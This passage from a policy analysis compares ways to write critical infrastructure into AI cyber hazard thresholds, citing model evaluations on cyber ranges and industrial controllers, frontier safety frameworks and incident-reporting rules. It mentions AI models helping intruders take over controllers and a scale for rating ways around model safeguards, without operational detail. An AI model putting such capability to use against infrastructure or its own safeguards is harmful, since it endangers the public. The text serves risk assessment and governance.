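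Slow patching may be the best argument for treating infrastructure differently, though nobody seems to have published it in this form. When a manufacturer publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. IAPS cites figures showing that the average time from disclosure of a flaw to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours by April 2026. It also cites a survey of 150 OT organisations in which only 15 percent applied patches at least monthly. A plant that patches once a quarter waits an average of 45 days for its next round, 54 times as long as the 20-hour average. The 20-hour figure covers only flaws that attackers went on to exploit, so the typical flaw is less urgent, but the gap would still be large even if these figures were well off.

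A few weeks' head start may be enough for a browser maker but almost useless to a water company. The Cloud Security Alliance expects many urgent patches to arrive at once for devices that operators can't take offline. An infrastructure tier could require a developer to give equipment makers and utilities access to a model months before its general release, and to help them isolate the equipment they can't patch. This answers the objection that safeguards are the same whatever the target, because even if the protections on the model are the same, infrastructure defenders need more time.

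The argument has two weaknesses. First, a long delay also keeps the model from everyone else who could use it for defence, and the delay loses its value once a competitor releases a similar model. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Second, a developer could give utilities a longer head start for every model in its general top tier, without testing any of them on industrial equipment.

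The OT industry seems more interested in getting help than in how developers classify their models. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. They cover basic security, using AI for defence in OT, and keeping services running during a disruption.

### Whether the four claims fit the same attack

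Each of the four claims is convincing for some attacks on infrastructure, but a separate tier is justified only if all four are true of the same attacks. The table shows how the claims apply to three kinds of attack.

| Attack | Graver harm? | Skills that general tests miss? | Can a developer tell before release? | Would a tier change anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware on a hospital's records | Yes, with evidence of deaths | No | Yes, with general tests | Very little |
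| Stopping or erasing poorly protected controllers | Sometimes, if the attack hits many sites or lasts for days | Few | Mostly | Perhaps, through earlier help for utilities |
| Making an industrial process dangerous | Potentially extreme, but with no known deaths so far | Yes | Only if the model passes | Yes, through a longer head start and stricter filters |

The best evidence that infrastructure attacks cause serious harm comes from hospital ransomware, which does not require special skills. Attacks like Stuxnet are the best evidence that such skills are needed, but no deaths from them are publicly known. An argument that cites hospital deaths to show that infrastructure attacks are grave, and Stuxnet to show that they are difficult, therefore combines evidence about two different hazards.

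Only attacks that try to make an industrial process dangerous come close to supporting all four claims for a separate tier. For these attacks, the claims about harm and skill are the strongest, because the physical danger is real even without a past case and general tests don't measure the ability to cause it. The claim that a tier would change what developers do is weaker, because they could provide most of the same help without one. The claim about judging a model before release is the weakest, because nobody has published a test of whether an AI model can defeat an independent safety system at a working plant, which is the ability that would best justify the tier.

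## Ways to write infrastructure into a hazard definition

A definition of AI cyber hazard could give infrastructure a separate tier, treat it as a reason to raise a rating, or make it a scenario that testers must consider or a skill to test on industrial equipment. It could also leave targets out and count only harm. The wordings below are illustrative and do not come from any law or framework.

| Design | Illustrative wording |
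|---|---|
| Listed-sector tier | "A model is in the top tier if it can substantially help someone attack an organisation in a sector listed in Annex A." |
| Aggravating factor | "Raise a model's cyber rating by one level if the ability that earned it would also work against a service on which at least 100,000 people depend." |
| Required scenario | "Every cyber assessment must examine whether the model could help someone interrupt an essential service, through either office computers or control equipment." |
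| Process-manipulation threshold | "A model reaches this threshold if, starting with network access to a controller, it can hold a realistic test process in a dangerous state for ten minutes despite a working safety system." |
| Consequences only | "A model is in the top tier if it makes it substantially more likely that a single cyberattack will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property." |

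### The closest real texts

One developer's threshold comes close to a listed-sector tier, but it refers to infrastructure in general instead of listing sectors. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it covers a model that would give a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing, a "substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure". The assessment calls this measurable. But such a student could probably stop an exposed village pump without any model, so on a literal reading almost every model would qualify. Another part of the threshold does include a comparison, since it requires the model to cut an expert's cost of breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold.

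Security teams already use something like an aggravating factor for software flaws. A CVSS base score doesn't account for whether the affected machine is exposed or important. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that CISA has therefore stopped basing federal patching deadlines on CVSS and adopted a decision framework that adds this context. An agency can supply the context because it knows its own machines, but a developer with an unreleased model can't.

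A target list can also help estimate harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sorts sectors from the American and British lists into four groups. Energy, water, chemicals and critical manufacturing are in a group that relies heavily on control systems, while healthcare and finance are among the data-rich targets. Unlike a single list of sectors, this grouping separates hospital ransomware from sabotage of a pump.

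When OpenAI assessed Astra, disruption of industrial control systems, operational technology or other critical infrastructure was a required scenario. It was one of three catastrophic scenarios, and for each one OpenAI considered whether Astra would reduce the skill, time, cost or effort an attacker needed. The weakness of this design is that a developer can consider a scenario without testing it. In one published test, Astra had to work out how programs function without seeing their source code, and it solved 99.2 percent of the tasks within four tries. Some of those programs were firmware, the software built into devices, but OpenAI describes no test on an industrial controller.

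No developer seems to have adopted a threshold for process manipulation. PLCBench could provide much of the test for one. Zhou and colleagues score each run by applying fixed rules to independent records of the network, the controller and the process, ignoring the AI agent's own account of what it did. Two laboratories with the same records would therefore reach the same score. The sample wording is stricter than PLCBench, since it requires a longer effect and a working safety system.

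The figures in the consequences-only wording come from California's SB 53, as summarised in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind's threshold is a looser version without figures.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Usable before release? | Same answer in different countries? | Covers hospital ransomware and other IT-borne outages? | Leaves out minor incidents? |
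|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed-sector tier | Poorly: there is no victim yet | No, unless they share a list | Yes, for listed sectors | No, unless it sets a minimum size |
| Aggravating factor | Only by assuming a target | Yes, if they define the service in the same way | Yes | Mostly: an easy attack starts from a low rating |
| Required scenario | Yes | Yes, if it doesn't refer to a national list | Yes, if it mentions office computers | Not applicable: it ranks nothing |
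| Process-manipulation threshold | Yes, once a good enough test exists | Yes, if they use the same test | No | Yes |
| Consequences only | Only through a forecast | Yes, if they set the same minimum | Only if the harm reaches the minimum | Yes, if it counts single attacks |

Treating infrastructure as an aggravating factor works much better for assessing an attack afterward than for assessing a model before release. Before release, almost every strong hacking model would go up a level, because essential services use the same browsers and operating systems as everyone else.

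Governments that define hazards only by their consequences can still set different thresholds for harm. The UK's National Risk Register, a government planning document, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). An attack that killed 200 people would meet California's death threshold but not the UK's.

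The period over which a rule counts harm can matter even more. Anterola and colleagues estimate the extra harm from AI for each type of attack. They multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the loss per success, then subtract the harm expected without AI. For a publicly available model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, they estimate $67.9 billion in extra harm a year, about 73 percent of it from phishing, email fraud and common malware.

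These figures are rough, since the researchers chose many of the inputs. They describe the large share from common crime as a modelling choice, and they set the benefit to defenders at zero. But the example shows how a rule based on yearly totals could put a model in the top tier because of many small frauds. SB 53 counts single incidents, so it would ignore them.

### The test cases that change places

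The browser chain, the self-spreading exploit and the cryptographic weakness all require a high level of general skill, so they would stay near the top under any of the designs, provided the drafter also kept a general capability scale. The rankings of the other three test cases would depend on the design.

An attack on the village water controller gets the top rating only under a tier that lists sectors and sets no minimum size. The aggravating factor doesn't apply, because the village has far fewer than 100,000 people. Logging in with a default password doesn't show that a model can manipulate an industrial process, and the likely harm is far below SB 53's thresholds. A low rating seems right for one village but not for a campaign against hundreds of them. The drafter would have to count everyone the campaign might affect for it to be rated higher.

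Hospital ransomware is in the top tier if healthcare is a listed sector, and the aggravating factor raises it by one level for a large hospital group. A process-manipulation threshold does not cover it. A rule requiring at least 50 deaths or serious injuries would also exclude it in most cases, since the American research on Medicare patients implies less than one death per attack. The low rating is defensible for a release decision, because criminals already have the methods and a model may add little, but it would be a serious mistake for a regulator deciding which attacks to investigate.

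The rating for manipulating a safety controller at a chemical plant also varies between designs, but for different reasons. Chemicals are on the American and British lists of critical sectors but not in the EU's CER Directive, so a tier based on that directive would miss the plant. An aggravating factor can only raise a rating that testers have already given. If they had tested a model only on office networks and rated it medium, the factor would raise that to high at most, even if the model was excellent at sabotage. Of the five designs, only the process-manipulation threshold would measure skill at sabotage directly.

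### Proposals for common thresholds

Several groups are trying to make cyber thresholds more alike, and none of the proposals described here uses a listed-sector tier. The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' frameworks mostly use versions of two thresholds, neither of which depends on the target. One is whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is whether it can carry out a whole attack without human help. The Forum also advises planning for attacks on infrastructure, so its approach combines a general capability scale with something like a required scenario.

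The Forum also notes that the frameworks generally don't set thresholds for help to highly skilled, well-resourced attackers. This gap is important for infrastructure because such groups carried out the best-known attempts at process manipulation, including Stuxnet and Triton. A model that helped a skilled team understand a chemical plant might meet neither threshold, since the team are not beginners and the model is not acting alone.

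Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum standard that any company could exceed. At its lowest level, a developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete the AI Security Institute's 32-step corporate cyber range within 100 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The shared minimum would have treated the two models alike, whereas OpenAI had a cyber threshold that applied to GPT-5.5 and Anthropic had none for Mythos Preview.

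The rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to keep the result from depending on one lucky attempt. With the type of interval used, however, a single success is always enough. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent would therefore trigger the rule in about 40 percent of ten-attempt tests. More attempts would make the outcome less dependent on luck.

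This minimum is a capability threshold that does not cover infrastructure, because the corporate range contains no industrial equipment. A drafter could add a matching threshold based on Cooling Tower, the institute's industrial range, but would also need a test that starts at the controller to cover a model like GPT-5.5.

Severity scales from the security industry mostly don't measure what kind of target is attacked. Anthropic and several partners have drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for rating ways around a model's safeguards, but none of the four measures listed by IT Brief New Zealand is the target. Resilient Cyber argues that such a scale will need context, such as which systems the model can reach. Adding that context would bring the scale closer to treating infrastructure as an aggravating factor. The security organisation OWASP is also drafting a scoring system, but it covers security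 weaknesses in AI systems, not attacks that AI makes possible.

Government institutes have concentrated on how to test AI systems. Their network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the EU, according to the AI Security Institute. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a joint exercise that year that tested AI agents on data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity. The network could help most with a process-manipulation threshold, because countries can apply one consistently only if they use the same test. Some members' governments can also use industrial laboratories that are not available to AI companies.

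### One rule for release and another for incidents

A drafter can combine the designs. Before release, a developer could apply a general capability threshold, examine the required scenario and, when good tests exist, add a threshold for process manipulation. After release, a target-based rule could determine which attacks the developer has to report. For example, the rule might read: "A developer must report any attack in which its model contributed to an interruption of an essential service that lasted more than 24 hours or affected more than 100,000 people."

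The figures in that sample come from the EU's rules on IT incidents in finance, which *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) recommends as a middle course. The rules also count incidents that affect more than 10 percent of an organisation's users. That measure would suit water companies less well, because a village supplier that loses its only pump for an hour may cut off all its customers. The sample leaves the measure out, so it would cover ten days of cancelled hospital treatment but not a short outage in one village.

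A single definition would be hard to use both for classifying models and for deciding which attacks to report, because mistakes have such different consequences. A developer that wrongly puts a model in the top tier may halt development for months, whereas reporting an attack that turns out to be minor takes up a little of officials' time. The reporting rule can therefore have a much lower threshold. If it used SB 53's figures, few of the infrastructure attacks known so far would qualify, and officials would learn very little from the reports.

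The evidence also differs. Before a model is released, there is no victim to consider. After an attack, investigators may never find out whether a model was involved, and even a developer that sees suspicious use of its model may not learn that a plant stopped. A reporting rule that requires proof of both the model's involvement and the stoppage would miss many cases.

Gomez and colleagues tested their eight criteria for raising an alarm on ten incidents, none of which was an attack that stopped an essential service. Two of the criteria would still be useful for infrastructure. The first triggers an alarm before anyone is harmed, much as countries must report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. It could require a report whenever a model helps an intruder take over an industrial controller, even if the service keeps running, as it did at the Polish wind and solar farms.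 The second criterion groups incidents with the same root cause, so attacks on 30 small water systems would count as one large incident rather than 30 minor ones.

Work on reporting is less advanced than work on thresholds. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), which proposes sharing information about AI misuse across borders, writes that reporting of real misuse has lagged behind pre-release testing. Better reports would improve thresholds, because Anterola and colleagues had to guess many figures that incident data could supply. Repeated reports of models helping intruders control industrial equipment, for example, would give developers a strong reason to test for that skill before the next release.
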